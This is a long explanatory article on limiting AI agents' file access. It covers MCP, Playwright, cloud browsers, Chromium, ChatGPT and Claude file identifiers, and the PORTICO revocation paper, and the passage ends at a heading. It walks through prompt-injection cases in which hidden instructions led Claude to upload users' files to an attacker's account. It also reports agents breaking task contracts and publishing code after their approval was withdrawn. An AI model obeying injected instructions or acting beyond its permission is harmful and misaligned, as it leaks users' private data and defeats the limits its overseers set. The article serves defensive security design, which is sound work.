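The group's goals include a production host that shows a file picker for tools that declare a file. The group may also consider presigned upload links, which would keep large files out of the tool call. A later version of its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol, adds downloads of large or protected files as a secondary goal.

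A separate Filesystems Working Group started on 24 August, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Filesystems Charter*. The group is extending Resources, the data that servers offer at their own addresses, with operations such as listing folders and writing files. The charter rules out a separate set of file operations, which an earlier proposal for file access through the host included. That proposal closed in January 2026.

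The two groups still have to agree on whether a tool that takes a file could accept a reference to a Resource instead, a question raised in the current Model Context Protocol charter. Accepting references would let an agent pass a short address instead of the file's contents. But the charter leaves authorization policy and the host's sandbox out of scope, so each host and server would still be responsible for limits such as one website, ten minutes or a single use.

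## File uploads by browser agents

Limits on file uploads are important for browser agents because an agent that can both read local files and browse the web can send a private document from the user's disk to an outside website in a single tool call. An agent with only one of these abilities cannot. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* notes that Anthropic's Cowork, for example, combines browser actions with work on local files.

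Web uploads have been fairly safe because users choose the files themselves in the file dialog. When an agent controls the browser, the agent makes that choice, and the page cannot detect the difference. The page's scripts can read the file as soon as the agent attaches it, and may send it before anyone clicks "Upload". A host that waits for that click before asking the user for approval may ask too late.

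### Playwright's workspace limit

Playwright is Microsoft's software for controlling web browsers, and its MCP server gives agents the same control. Suppose Maria's agent has her accountant's upload page open. Based on the examples in Playwright's *File Upload*, it would make three calls:

```
browser_click       { target: "e8" }
browser_file_upload { paths: ["/Users/maria/Documents/tax-2025.pdf"] }
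browser_click       { target: "e12" }
```

The first call clicks the button that opens the page's file dialog. No other tool will then run until the agent supplies absolute paths or cancels the dialog. The last call clicks the page's "Upload" button. The calls don't specify a website because the file goes to whichever page is open. A separate tool, `browser_drop`, simulates dragging a file onto the page.

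By default, Playwright accepts only files inside the workspace roots that the host lists through MCP. If the host lists no roots, the limit is the server's working folder, normally the one it was started in. A January 2026 release introduced this limit, according to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*. The same release blocked `file://` addresses, which an agent could otherwise use to open local files in the browser, as in the attack on Comet. The switch `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` removes both restrictions, so a user who only wants to upload a photo from Downloads must also allow uploads from other folders and access to `file://` addresses.

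If the only root is `/Users/maria/projects/website`, an injected instruction to upload Maria's SSH key fails. The agent can still upload anything in the project to any website, including unpublished code and any configuration file that contains passwords. The legitimate upload of the tax return also fails, because the return is outside the project. Maria could copy the return into an otherwise empty folder and make that the only root, rather than add all of Documents.

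The limit applies to files, but an agent can also upload text. `browser_drop` accepts data written directly into the call, so if another tool has read a file outside the workspace, the agent can drop that file's contents onto a page. Playwright also offers `browser_run_code_unsafe`, which runs any JavaScript from the agent in the server's process. Playwright warns that this is equivalent to remote code execution and that only trusted clients should have it, but a trusted client may still be running a model that follows an injected instruction.

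Playwright's *Configuration* describes separate lists of allowed and blocked websites. Maria could reproduce two of the restrictions in her file reference by allowing only her accountant's site and keeping only the return in the workspace. However, the lists apply to the whole browser, so she couldn't use them to allow one file for her accountant and another for her bank. They also don't cover redirects, so an allowed page could send the browser to a site she hasn't allowed. Playwright's documentation describes both the lists and the file limit as conveniences, "not a security boundary", and recommends relying on the client's permissions for real isolation.

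Playwright does use something like a handle for passwords. The user stores them in a file, the agent types a placeholder, and the server enters the real value in the page. But each entry pairs a placeholder with a value and has no field for a website, so an injected instruction could presumably get the agent to enter a password on the wrong site.

### After the deprecation of Roots

The version of MCP that deprecated Roots also changed how a server gets the list. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the server now answers a tool call with a result marked as needing more input, and the host repeats the call with the list attached. The server can no longer send the host a separate request for the list.

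Playwright still appears to use Roots. In November, its documentation still described the limit in terms of workspace roots. The release notes in NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.79* and *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.80*, from August and early September, mention no change to the limit.

As hosts stop sending roots, Playwright will presumably fall back on the working folder more often, which could make the limit stricter or much looser. If a desktop application starts the server in Maria's home folder, the limit will allow access to nearly all her files, including her SSH keys. MCP advises developers to list the permitted folders in the server's configuration instead of using roots. But Playwright documents an option that removes the limit and no option for listing permitted folders.

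### Files in a cloud browser

Several companies run browsers for agents on their own servers. These browsers cannot open files on the user's disk, so something has to copy a file to the server before the agent can attach it to a page. Security then depends partly on who chooses which files to copy.

**Browserless** gives the agent what it calls a claim ticket. Browserless' *How to Transfer Files with a Web Agent* describes an upload in two steps. First, a command copies the file to Browserless and returns a ticket such as `browserless-download://9f3a...`. The agent then uses the ticket to attach the file:

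```
uploadFile { selector: "input[type=file]",
             files: [{ handle: "browserless-download://9f3a..." }] }
```

The file's contents stay on the server and never enter the model's context. The company chose this design mainly because of cost. It estimates that a 2 MB file takes up about half a million tokens, the units of text a model processes.

Browserless deletes files after 15 minutes, or as soon as the session they are attached to disconnects. Sessions last for only one call unless the agent asks to keep them open, so files can be deleted much sooner than 15 minutes. The agent can fetch a downloaded file only once. Browserless doesn't describe a similar limit for uploads, any restriction by website, or any check that would stop another session on the same account from using a ticket before the file is deleted.

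The ticket is also not evidence that Maria chose the file. In Browserless's example, the model chooses the file's path and runs the command that copies it, so an injected instruction could make it copy her SSH key instead. When the MCP server runs on her computer, the agent doesn't need a ticket and passes a path for the server to read. Browserless's *Upload and download files* also has an absolute path in its sample prompt.

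Steel's *Upload & Download Files in Browser Agent Sessions* describes a safer arrangement. The developer's program uploads a file to one browser session, gets back a path inside that session, and uses the path to fill in the page's file field. If the program uploads only the tax return, the agent has no other file of Maria's to attach, whatever path it writes.

Steel also offers global files, which belong to a whole organisation and remain available for later sessions. Developers don't have to upload the same document repeatedly, but they must keep one customer's files out of another's session. If Maria's accountant used Steel for all its clients, a mistake in its software could put another client's return in her session. Steel advises developers to tie permission to the task or customer that owns the file and to avoid showing storage paths to the model. It also warns that ending a session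 is not a data-retention policy, so developers have to plan deletion separately.

**Browser Use** provides a presigned link for uploading a file to its servers. According to its *Agent Session Upload File Presigned Url*, the developer requests a link for a particular session and gives the file's name, type and size (up to 10 MB). The response includes the number of seconds until the link expires.

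The link's expiry limits only when the developer can copy the file in. The agent refers to the stored file by name, so if the link expired at 14:10, the agent could still attach Maria's return to a web page at 14:12. For files that the browser downloads, Browser Use's *List Browser Session Downloads* describes links that expire after 15 minutes.

Some companies restrict transfers further. Box's *Upload and download binary with MCP* describes temporary links that work once and are tied to the user's current sign-in session. These links only cover transfers between Box's storage and the agent's working environment, not a later upload to another site. As of July 2026, Browserbase, which also runs cloud browsers, did not yet let users upload files to its hosted agent.

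### Upload tokens in Chromium

The browser also checks uploads. Chromium runs web pages in separate processes from the network service, which exchanges data with websites. Neither can open the user's files freely, so the more trusted browser process opens them. When a request includes a file, the network service gives the browser process the file's path and a number identifying the process that started the request.

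In the existing Chromium code, the browser process checks whether a page's process may read the file, but it skips this check if the request carries the number that marks it as started by the browser process itself. An attacker who took over the network service could therefore supply that number with the path of any file, and the browser process would open the file as a confused deputy.

The random tokens that Jaju proposed in May 2026 would close this gap. When the browser process starts an upload, it creates a token and records the file's path with it. The network service must send the token when it requests the file, and the browser process checks it against its record. For uploads that the browser process starts, the transfer must begin within ten minutes but may finish later. A token for an upload started by a web page lasts as long as the page's process.

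Reviewers agreed that the problem was important but found the solution too complicated. Alex Moshchuk pointed out that files uploaded by web pages already pass through the network service, so tokens cannot hide them from an attacker who controls it. Besides the simple list of permitted paths, Moshchuk suggested an object that lets the network service open one particular file. This would be closer to a true capability, because a process cannot create such an object by making up a string.

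Another reviewer, Adam Rice, preferred tokens to these objects because Chromium sometimes has to copy a request. Copying a token is easy, while copying the object requires an extra message between processes.

Chromium had not merged the change by 11 June 2026, when the reviewers were still discussing the alternatives. Jaju had offered to simplify the change. Moshchuk mentioned plans for a data type for paths the user has chosen, which would let the browser refuse to upload files at any other path.

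These tokens were not designed to stop prompt injection. The proposed record contains a path and a time but does not name a website. Chromium would presumably accept a file that an agent attached through the browser's normal controls.

### Letting a page request an attachment

WebMCP is a draft interface that lets a web page offer its own tools to an agent. One proposal would let such a tool request a file while it is running. Maria's accountant could write:

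```
await agent.requestUserInteraction(async () => { ... }, {
    requestAttachments: [{ name: "tax_return",
                           accept: "application/pdf" }] });
```

The browser agent would show a file dialog and return the file's contents to the page, much as an ordinary "Choose file" button does. The proposal is mainly meant for convenience. If the agent created a document during the conversation, the user would not have to download and re-upload it.

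The page that requests the file receives it, so this arrangement ties the file to a website without a separate field. But a malicious page could make the same request, and the proposal does not require the dialog to name the website. It also does not specify whether the user has to confirm each file the agent created earlier.

The proposal is still at an early stage. In March 2026, *webmachinelearning/webmcp Issues* listed it as untriaged, meaning that the maintainers had not yet assessed it. In June, the W3C (2026) published minutes that record a plan to replace `requestUserInteraction`, the call that the proposal would extend. The replacement has three modes ("interactive", "form" and "url"), but none specifically for attachments.

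WebMCP itself could also change. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft report and is not on the W3C standards track. In October, Chrome for Developers (2026) still described it as an experimental feature being tested. Agents can already use it, however. Playwright began offering pages' WebMCP tools to agents by default that month, according to Releasebot's *Playwright Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

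### Checking the destination website

| System | How the agent or browser identifies the file | Time limit | Is the website part of the file check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright | Absolute path | None | No; a separate list covers the whole browser |
| Browserless, hosted | Claim ticket | 15 minutes, or end of session | No restriction described |
| Steel | Path inside the session | Left to the developer | No restriction described |
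| Browser Use | File name | On the link for copying the file in | No field |
| Chromium's proposed tokens | Token and path | Ten minutes to start, for uploads by the browser process | No |
| WebMCP proposal | The user's choice in a dialog | None described | The requesting page receives the file |

Existing systems do not limit a file to a particular website, but a host that controls the browser could add this check. Before attaching Maria's return, it could compare the origin in her record with the origin of the part of the page that contains the file field. The origin of the whole page would not be enough, because a page can embed content from other sites. For example, if the accountant's portal embedded an upload form from a document-storage company, the host would refuse to attach the return until Maria approved that company's origin too.

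Even then, the check would be weaker than in the worked example, where the host sends the file itself. In a browser, the host gives the file to the page, and the page's scripts determine where it is sent and how many times. The host can count how often it attaches the file but cannot reliably limit how often the page uploads it. The host could regain that control by sending the file directly, but only if the accountant's site accepted uploads made outside its own page.

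## File identifiers in ChatGPT and Claude

When Maria attaches a file to a conversation in ChatGPT or Claude, the company stores a copy on its servers and gives it an identifier. The assistant can work with that copy without access to her disk. These identifiers resemble the handle in the worked example but have fewer restrictions. In late 2025 and early 2026, security researchers showed that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's files to a stranger's account.

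### Passing a file to a ChatGPT app

A ChatGPT app is an MCP server that ChatGPT connects to, sometimes with a small interface of its own inside the conversation. Suppose Maria's accountant offers one with a tool called `submit_return`. OpenAI's *Reference* explains how such a tool requests a file. The developer names the argument in a list called `openai/fileParams`:

```
"_meta": { "openai/fileParams": ["tax_return"] }
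```

When the model calls the tool, ChatGPT fills in the argument:

```
"tax_return": {
  "file_id":      "file_...",
  "download_url": "https://...",
  "mime_type":    "application/pdf",
  "file_name":    "tax-2025.pdf" }
```

The accountant's server then downloads the return from the link. ChatGPT always supplies the identifier and the link, but may leave out the file's type and name.

The model chooses which file to send, but according to Skybridge, a toolkit for building these apps, it can choose only among files already in the conversation. A developer in the forum thread *How to pass generated images from conversation into ChatGPT app?* found that ChatGPT takes a path in its own sandbox, such as `/mnt/data/image.png`, and replaces it with the identifier and link. An injected instruction therefore can't use this route to reach Maria's disk. But if she attached a bank statement earlier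 in the conversation, the instruction could make the model send the statement instead of the return, or send the return to a different app.

Since March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, an app's interface has also been able to open a picker that lets Maria choose from the files she has already uploaded to ChatGPT. The files she picks come back already authorised for that app. This is close to a powerbox, but it depends on a file library that not every user has.

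The same `openai/fileParams` declaration works differently in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can run on the user's own computer. Chow's *add Codex Apps sediment file remapping* describes a change that hides the file fields from the model and has it write an absolute local path instead. Codex then uploads the file and fills in the fields itself. The description mentions no limit on the paths, so an injected instruction could get the model to write the path to Maria's SSH key, and only Codex's sandbox settings or an approval prompt might stop the upload. The same declaration may therefore let the model choose among Maria's attachments in ChatGPT but among most of her files in Codex.

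### How long the link works

OpenAI describes the download link as temporary but doesn't say how long it lasts or who can use it. For GPT Actions, an older way to connect ChatGPT to outside services, OpenAI's *Sending and returning files with GPT Actions* gives the link a lifetime of five minutes. The sample link there resembles the presigned links described earlier and doesn't name the receiving service, so anyone who obtained it before it expired could presumably download the file.

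An app can still get access to a file after its link expires, because the app's interface can give ChatGPT the file's identifier and get a new link. That exchange goes through ChatGPT, so an identifier copied from a log should be much less useful to a stranger than a live link. According to mcp-use, another developer toolkit, putting an identifier in the model's context doesn't attach the file or give the model access to its contents.

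None of this affects the copy the accountant's server has already downloaded. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) advises organisations to treat anything sent to a custom app as shared externally.

### When ChatGPT asks first

A confirmation prompt could let the user spot the wrong file or the wrong app. OpenAI's *Plugins* requires developers to label an action as a write action if it uploads files or otherwise sends data out, so that ChatGPT can ask the user first. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether apps ask every time, before making changes, or only before important changes.

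But the developer supplies the label, and the right one isn't always obvious. OpenAI's own sample file tool, `analyze_file`, is labeled read-only because it doesn't modify the file, but the file still goes to the developer's server. If Maria had chosen to approve only changes, ChatGPT might send her return to a tool like this without asking.

Enterprise administrators can set stricter controls by limiting the values that the model may put in a tool's arguments. For example, they can allow Google Drive files to be shared only with addresses at an approved domain. ChatGPT enforces these limits regardless of what the model has read. They are the nearest equivalent to the origin field in Maria's record, but administrators set them for a tool, so they apply to every file that tool handles.

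### Purpose labels

Developers who build software on OpenAI's models use a separate file interface, in which every file has a `purpose` field. The permitted values are broad categories such as `fine-tune` (files for training a model), `vision` and `evals`, so the field can't restrict a file to a specific task such as preparing a tax return. OpenAI describes one value, `user_data`, as a "flexible file type for any purpose".

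Files labelled `batch` expire after 30 days by default, while others stay until someone deletes them. According to a table in *File uploads error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers can download a file again if it is labelled `vision` but not if it is labelled `user_data`. But if the accountant's software uploaded Maria's return as `user_data`, the label would not stop the software from using it for an unrelated request next month.

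### Claude's shared workspaces

Anthropic offers a similar interface. Developers upload a file once, receive an identifier such as `file_011CNha8iCJcU1wXNR6q4V8w`, and include it in later requests instead of sending the file again.

The identifier works throughout a workspace, which is a division of a developer's account. Anthropic's *Files API* warns that any API key (the secret a program uses to identify its account) with access to the workspace can use every file uploaded there, whichever end user, conversation or session the file came from. Suppose the accountant's software keeps every client's return in one workspace and accepts file identifiers from clients' browsers. A client who got hold of Maria's identifier could ask Claude to summarise her return. Anthropic tells developers never to accept identifiers from users, and to keep their own record of which file belongs to whom. For firm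 separation, it recommends one workspace per customer.

A program with the key can list every file in the workspace through the interface, so it doesn't need to know an identifier. The random characters in an identifier protect Maria's file only from people who don't have a key.

Files stay until someone deletes them, unless the developer set an expiry of between one hour and 90 days at upload. The ten-minute expiry in Maria's record is below the minimum, so a host would have to delete the file itself when the ten minutes are up. After a file expires, its contents are unavailable through the interface, but Anthropic may keep them for a time for safety review. Unlike on an ordinary disk, nobody can edit a file after upload, so an identifier always refers to the same contents, which can't change between when the file is checked and when it is opened.

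The table compares these arrangements with the fields in Maria's record. The first entry for OpenAI's developer interface is inferred from MetaCPAN's copy of the interface description, according to which OpenAI counts file storage by project.

| | File passed to a ChatGPT app | OpenAI's developer interface | Claude's developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the identifier | The app, through ChatGPT | Probably the whole project | The whole workspace |
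| Default lifetime | Temporary link; none stated for the identifier | Until deleted, or 30 days for `batch` | Until deleted |
| Optional expiry | None described | 1 hour to 30 days | 1 hour to 90 days |
| Purpose | No field | A category | No field |
| Number of uses | No field | No field | No field |

### Paths inside a container

An agent that runs code usually needs a real file with a path. Both companies can copy a stored file into a container, an isolated environment with its own file system. In OpenAI's version, the developer starts an agent session and gives the identifier together with a destination:

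```
{ "type": "file_id",
  "file_id": "file_...",
  "path": "/workspace/tax-2025.pdf" }
```

OpenAI's *Files and artifacts* explains that the destination must be inside `/workspace`, must not already exist and must not pass through a symbolic link. With Claude, the developer puts the identifier in a `container_upload` block, which sends the file to the container where Claude runs code.

From then on the agent uses an ordinary path. The path is much less dangerous here than on Maria's computer because the container doesn't hold the rest of her files. An injected instruction to open `/Users/maria/.ssh/id_ed25519` would fail because the container has no such file. In claude.ai, the container's file system lasts for one session and has no connection to the user's own, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

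But the agent can still open every file the developer put there, which can be 50 files at the start of an OpenAI session. Copies can also remain after the original permission ends. OpenAI publishes whatever the agent saves under `/workspace/outputs`, and those copies remain after the container expires. If the agent saved a copy of Maria's return there, someone would have to delete it separately. Claude's interface has a field called `scope` that can record which session created a file. Anthropic describes this as the context of the file's creation, so the field records where the file came from but doesn't restrict its use.

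Cowork deliberately weakens the separation. Anthropic designed it to run code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and to make the connected folder available inside that machine, so a path there could lead to a real document. Cowork can connect the folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletion. Since July 2026 the code has run on Anthropic's servers by default, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). Anthropic's help pages state that these cloud sessions can reach local files only in folders the user has connected, and only through the desktop app while it is online.

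### Leaks through Anthropic's file interface

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to send a user's data out of claude.ai's container. By default, code that Claude ran could contact only a short list of websites, most of them sources of software packages, but the list also included Anthropic's API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a demonstration in which a user asked Claude to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. Claude saved text from one of the user's earlier conversations to a file, then uploaded it through Anthropic's file API with the attacker's API key, so the file appeared in the attacker's account.

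Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying it was a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. By 30 October it had confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed the closure on an error in its process.

The gap was still open when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor published the Cowork attack described earlier. The stolen file in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a variant also worked on Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injected instructions better. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

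The network filter worked as designed and let the request through because Anthropic's address was on the list. It did not check whose account would receive the file, which is the weakness listed beside the origin field in Maria's record.

Opaque identifiers made no difference, because they don't control where an agent sends contents it can already read. The attacker never needed the identifier of any file the victim had stored. The upload created a new copy with a new identifier in the attacker's own workspace, so the workspace rule correctly gave the attacker access. Anthropic's current rule that nobody can download an uploaded file would not help much, since PromptArmor's attacker could ask Claude what the document contained.

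Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the token issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the machine because, to Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. Rehberger had proposed much the same remedy in October, suggesting that the sandbox be allowed to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reported the change in July. Anthropic describes the proxy for Cowork, but it is less clear whether claude.ai received it too.

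Anthropic also concluded that allowing a website means allowing every function that website offers. Rehberger suspected that other sites on claude.ai's list could be abused in a similar way, and a proxy for Anthropic's interface wouldn't affect those. Anthropic could close its own gap fairly easily because it issues the tokens and knows which account each belongs to. Maria's host has no such information about her accountant's portal. To prevent an upload to a stranger's account there, the host would need to hold the login for the right account and refuse to send the return with any other. This again depends on the portal accepting direct uploads.

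## PORTICO: handles that end with the subtask

Maria's file reference expires after ten minutes because someone had to guess how long the upload would take. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) proposes ending a permission when the work that needed it ends. The paper is about coding agents, which often keep access to a file for a whole task although they need it for only one step. It calls this leftover permission lingering authority. Its solution is PORTICO, a program between the model and its tools that gives the agent a handle when a step needs a file and cancels the handle when that step ends.

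### A timeout repair, turn by turn

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a software project. The change starts in `src/api.py` and continues into `src/serialization.py`. At first the agent can access only `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs those tests.

| Turn | What the agent does | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the task never needs this note |
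| 2 | Requests access to `src/serialization.py` | Creates a read handle and a write handle for the next turn |
| 3 | Reads the file, then edits it | Permits both, each through its own handle |
| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Ends the grant and removes both handles |
| 5 | Uses an old serialization handle again | Refuses, because the grant has ended |
| 6 | Tries the packaging note again | Refuses, as before |

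Both files are inside the project folder, so the coding agents described earlier could have read either one at any time without a permission prompt. PORTICO never opens the note, and it opens the serialization file only between turns 2 and 4. The model may still have the file's name and whatever it read there in its context, but it needs a new grant to open the file again.

A grant can also end long before the task does. In another example, an agent repairing a page renderer can read a note while it inspects the problem. It then loses access to the note but keeps access to the source file and the tests, which it needs for the repair.

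### The task contract

Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract. In simplified form, the contract for the timeout repair looks like this:

```
from the start:
    src/api.py                     read, write
    tests/test_api.py              read, write
on request:
    src/serialization.py           read, write
    tests/test_serialization.py    read
    until the tests pass, or the subtask or phase ends
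never:
    notes/packaging.md             read
    requirements.txt               write
    any website
```

The contract's author chooses the files, whereas Maria would choose them in a dialog. The agent decides only whether and when to request the files listed under "on request". This suits work where someone can list the files in advance but can't predict when the agent will need them.

To access a file, the agent first sends a request that names the file and what it wants to do with it. PORTICO looks for a matching rule in the contract and, if it finds one, issues a grant with handles such as `g0001:r1`. On its next turn, the agent can invoke a tool with one of these handles. The request itself never opens the file, so each grant adds an extra turn.

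Each handle works for one task, one file and one kind of operation. It also belongs to an epoch, a period that ends when the grant closes. If the agent later gets a second grant for the same file, it receives new handles. The old ones remain invalid, even if an attacker plants an instruction that contains one.

Only events from sources that PORTICO trusts can close a grant. These include the result of a test that PORTICO started itself, a change of subtask or phase reported by the software that runs the workflow, and a revocation by a logged-in person. Reopening a closed grant also requires a trusted event, such as a new phase or a human approval. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO only logs the statement.

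The agent can still influence one of these events, because it writes the code that the tests check. It could follow an injected instruction to leave a test failing, and the grant would then stay open until the subtask, phase or run ended. A timer would limit the delay, but the example contract doesn't have one.

### The test for each call

PORTICO applies one test before it permits a call:

`J(α, s) = global_ok(α, G) ∧ phase_ok(α, φ) ∧ (init(α, E₀, τ, s) ∨ live(α, L, Λ, s))`

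Here `∧` means "and", `∨` means "or", `s` is the current state and `τ` is the task. The symbol `α` stands for the capability that the agent wants to use, which combines a description of the operation with the details of its handle. The call may run only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The contract's absolute prohibitions, `G`, do not forbid it.
- The current phase of the work, `φ`, allows it.
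- Either the agent had this permission from the start (`E₀`), or the handle belongs to an open grant in the list `L` that none of the closing rules `Λ` has ended.

The edit in turn 3 meets all three conditions. The same edit in turn 5 would fail the last condition because the grant is no longer in `L`. The packaging note always fails the first condition.

The formula has no term for the model's explanation. The description of an operation includes an intent, but PORTICO checks it against the contract, the current phase and its own catalogue of tools. The model's stated intent can at most help PORTICO find the rule to check. An injected instruction could make the model give any reason, as with the purpose of Maria's upload.

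The test checks a call against the contract, but the contract may not match what the task needs. Santos-Grueiro treats real need as a separate, ideal condition that PORTICO can only approximate.

### Closing grants, with everything else equal

The most useful experiments compare PORTICO with a version that starts with the same files and issues the same grants at the same turns but never closes the grants. Most use Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small coding model.

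In the first experiment, the agent tried to reread a temporary file after its grant had closed. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs and made the same decisions up to the reread. PORTICO then rejected the reread in all ten runs, while the other version permitted it every time.

The second experiment replays six fixed sequences of calls that attempt a forbidden write using an old handle. Two follow-ups cover two cases each of file writes, changes to Git (the project's version history) and network requests. One follow-up is scripted. In the other, Qwen3-Coder uses a handle properly and then receives a malicious instruction to use it again.

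| Test after the grant closed | Cases or runs per version | Permitted by PORTICO | Permitted when grants stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading a file | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed sequences of writes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Scripted file, Git and network actions | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The same actions with a live model | 6 | 0 | 6 |

These results were almost inevitable, because a version that never closes grants will honour old handles. They confirm that PORTICO's revocation works and that, in the first experiment, it did not stop any tasks from being completed. They do not show how often an agent would reuse an old handle in ordinary work, and Santos-Grueiro does not present them as attack rates. The ten runs include repeats of the same tasks, which Santos-Grueiro treats as checks of reproducibility, not independent samples.

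**Showing the model fewer options.** PORTICO rejects closed handles and also removes them from the model's list of options. To see whether the shorter list helps, the paper tested a version that shows the model many more possible actions but enforces the same rules. Across four tasks with five runs each, neither version carried out a forbidden action, but blocked attempts rose from 67 under PORTICO to 84 with the longer list. Each version finished only 5 of its 20 runs. In a second check on eight other tasks, the longer list had fewer blocked attempts, 39 compared with 48 under PORTICO. The two checks together give little evidence that hiding options reduces bad attempts in general.

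**Comparison with ordinary restrictions.** The main study included 68 tasks, each run five times. Seventeen of them contained tempting but forbidden files. An agent with full access broke the contract in every run of these 17 tasks, and an agent in a coarse sandbox broke it in 86% of runs. PORTICO had no violations, but the contract it enforced was also the standard for scoring, so this mainly shows that it enforces the contract as written.

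On 37 repair tasks, PORTICO completed 87% of runs, compared with 97% for a fixed list of allowed files. With on-request grants turned off, it completed 21%. The grants therefore let PORTICO complete most of the runs that a narrow starting set would have blocked.

In a smaller test, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted three tasks. None of them broke the contract under PORTICO, but GPT-5.5 broke it in two tasks when it had full access. Gemini finished all three tasks with full access but only one under PORTICO, and it did no better when the grants stayed open.

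The paper also reports a test on 14 tasks from eight real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Qwen3-Coder ran each task once under each of six sets of restrictions. It completed every run without a violation, even with full access, so the test shows that PORTICO can work on real projects but not that it makes them safer.

A supplementary test covered 42 pairings of a task with a model setup. PORTICO succeeded in 31, while the version that kept grants open succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some models failed to request a new one. The lower success rate is the clearest drawback of revocation in the paper. Santos-Grueiro argues that an unfinished task is at least visible, whereas a leftover permission can go unnoticed.

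### Events and timers

A timer can end a permission too early or too late. In the worked example, the agent got stuck and missed Maria's 14:10 deadline by two minutes, although she still wanted the upload. If she had allowed several uses and the agent had needed only one, at 14:03, the reference would have stayed open for seven minutes after the agent had finished with it.

Closing the reference on an event avoids both mistakes if the host observes the event. For Maria, the event could be the accountant's site confirming that it has the return. But if the connection drops and the confirmation never arrives, nothing triggers the host to close the reference.

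Microsoft has used both methods for the tokens that let programs such as Outlook reach a user's email. These tokens last an hour by default. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes, but they made the service less reliable "without eliminating risks". It now also notifies services like Exchange of events such as an administrator disabling an account, and those services then stop accepting that user's tokens. Programs that support these events get tokens that last up to 28 hours.

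The event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and some group membership changes take up to a day. If the event never arrived, a 28-hour token would leave the account exposed for much longer than a one-hour token. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good".

A notice that took 15 minutes to reach the host would arrive after Maria's reference had expired. PORTICO avoids most of this delay because it runs the tests itself and processes the result before the agent's next call. A file reference would probably work best with both a time limit and a completion event, ending at whichever comes first. Maria could then allow an hour for the upload, since the confirmation would normally end the reference much sooner.

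Closing a grant is harder when several grants cover the same file. Suppose one grant opens `src/serialization.py` for editing and another opens it for a later review. The second grant should stay in effect when the first ends. A host that stores only a list of open files can't determine whether to remove `src/serialization.py` from the list at that point.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) proves the general point that two histories can leave everyone with the same permissions today and still require opposite decisions after the same revocation. The host therefore has to record which grant each permission came from, as PORTICO does. The model's own notes are a poor substitute for this record. In the paper's tests, four models answered at most 2 of 16 pairs of cases correctly when given a short extract of past events, and 15 or 16 when a trusted system also supplied the current decision.

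### Calls already under way

PORTICO processes one call at a time, so a grant always closes before the next call begins. Many agents make calls in parallel. If PORTICO allowed this, it could approve a write, close the grant when the tests passed a moment later, and still let the write go ahead. To prevent this, it would have to check the handle again immediately before the write, or process the closure and the write in a fixed order. The transactions on Maria's record do this for her upload.

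A follow-up, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), collects 17 security flaws of this kind, since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the software did something that the user's approval did not cover. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as someone rewriting the approved script. The count doesn't measure how common such flaws are, since 13 of the 17 come from OpenClaw.

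The follow-up also tested agents that fixed bugs and then published the code. After an agent had read its approval to publish, the owner withdrew that approval without telling it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran four times each. All 12 runs published to the live version when the publishing service did not check the approval again. When the service did check, none could publish there, and in 11 runs the agent published to a test version for which it had separate permission.

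Telling the agent about a change also helps. In another set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 without valid permission when it received no notice of the change, and only one of 36 when it did. But a permission can end after the agent reads its last notice, so the service still has to check that the permission is valid.

This is harder when one service grants the permission and another carries out the action. The follow-up has the first service issue a single-use reservation that expires quickly. If someone revokes the permission after that, the reservation still works until it expires, so event-based revocation can still depend on a timer at the last step. Making the reservation very short blocks legitimate work. In a test with 16 simultaneous workers on one desktop computer, almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, while about 99% finished within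 one second.

### Calls that bypass the check

PORTICO can only stop calls that pass through it. It checks which files and websites a shell command uses, and it either refuses commands it can't classify or asks for approval. But the timeout contract lets the agent edit a test file and then run it. A test is a program, so the agent could write one that opens the packaging note by its path. PORTICO would receive only a permitted test command, so it would depend on a separate sandbox to block the read.

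*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a script that the agent wrote earlier makes a Git commit. The ActPlane system checks actions inside the operating system's kernel, so it also covers programs started by other programs. The checks added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks. ActPlane has gaps too, since a rule that blocks the `git` command would not block a different program that does the same thing.

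### Who writes the contract

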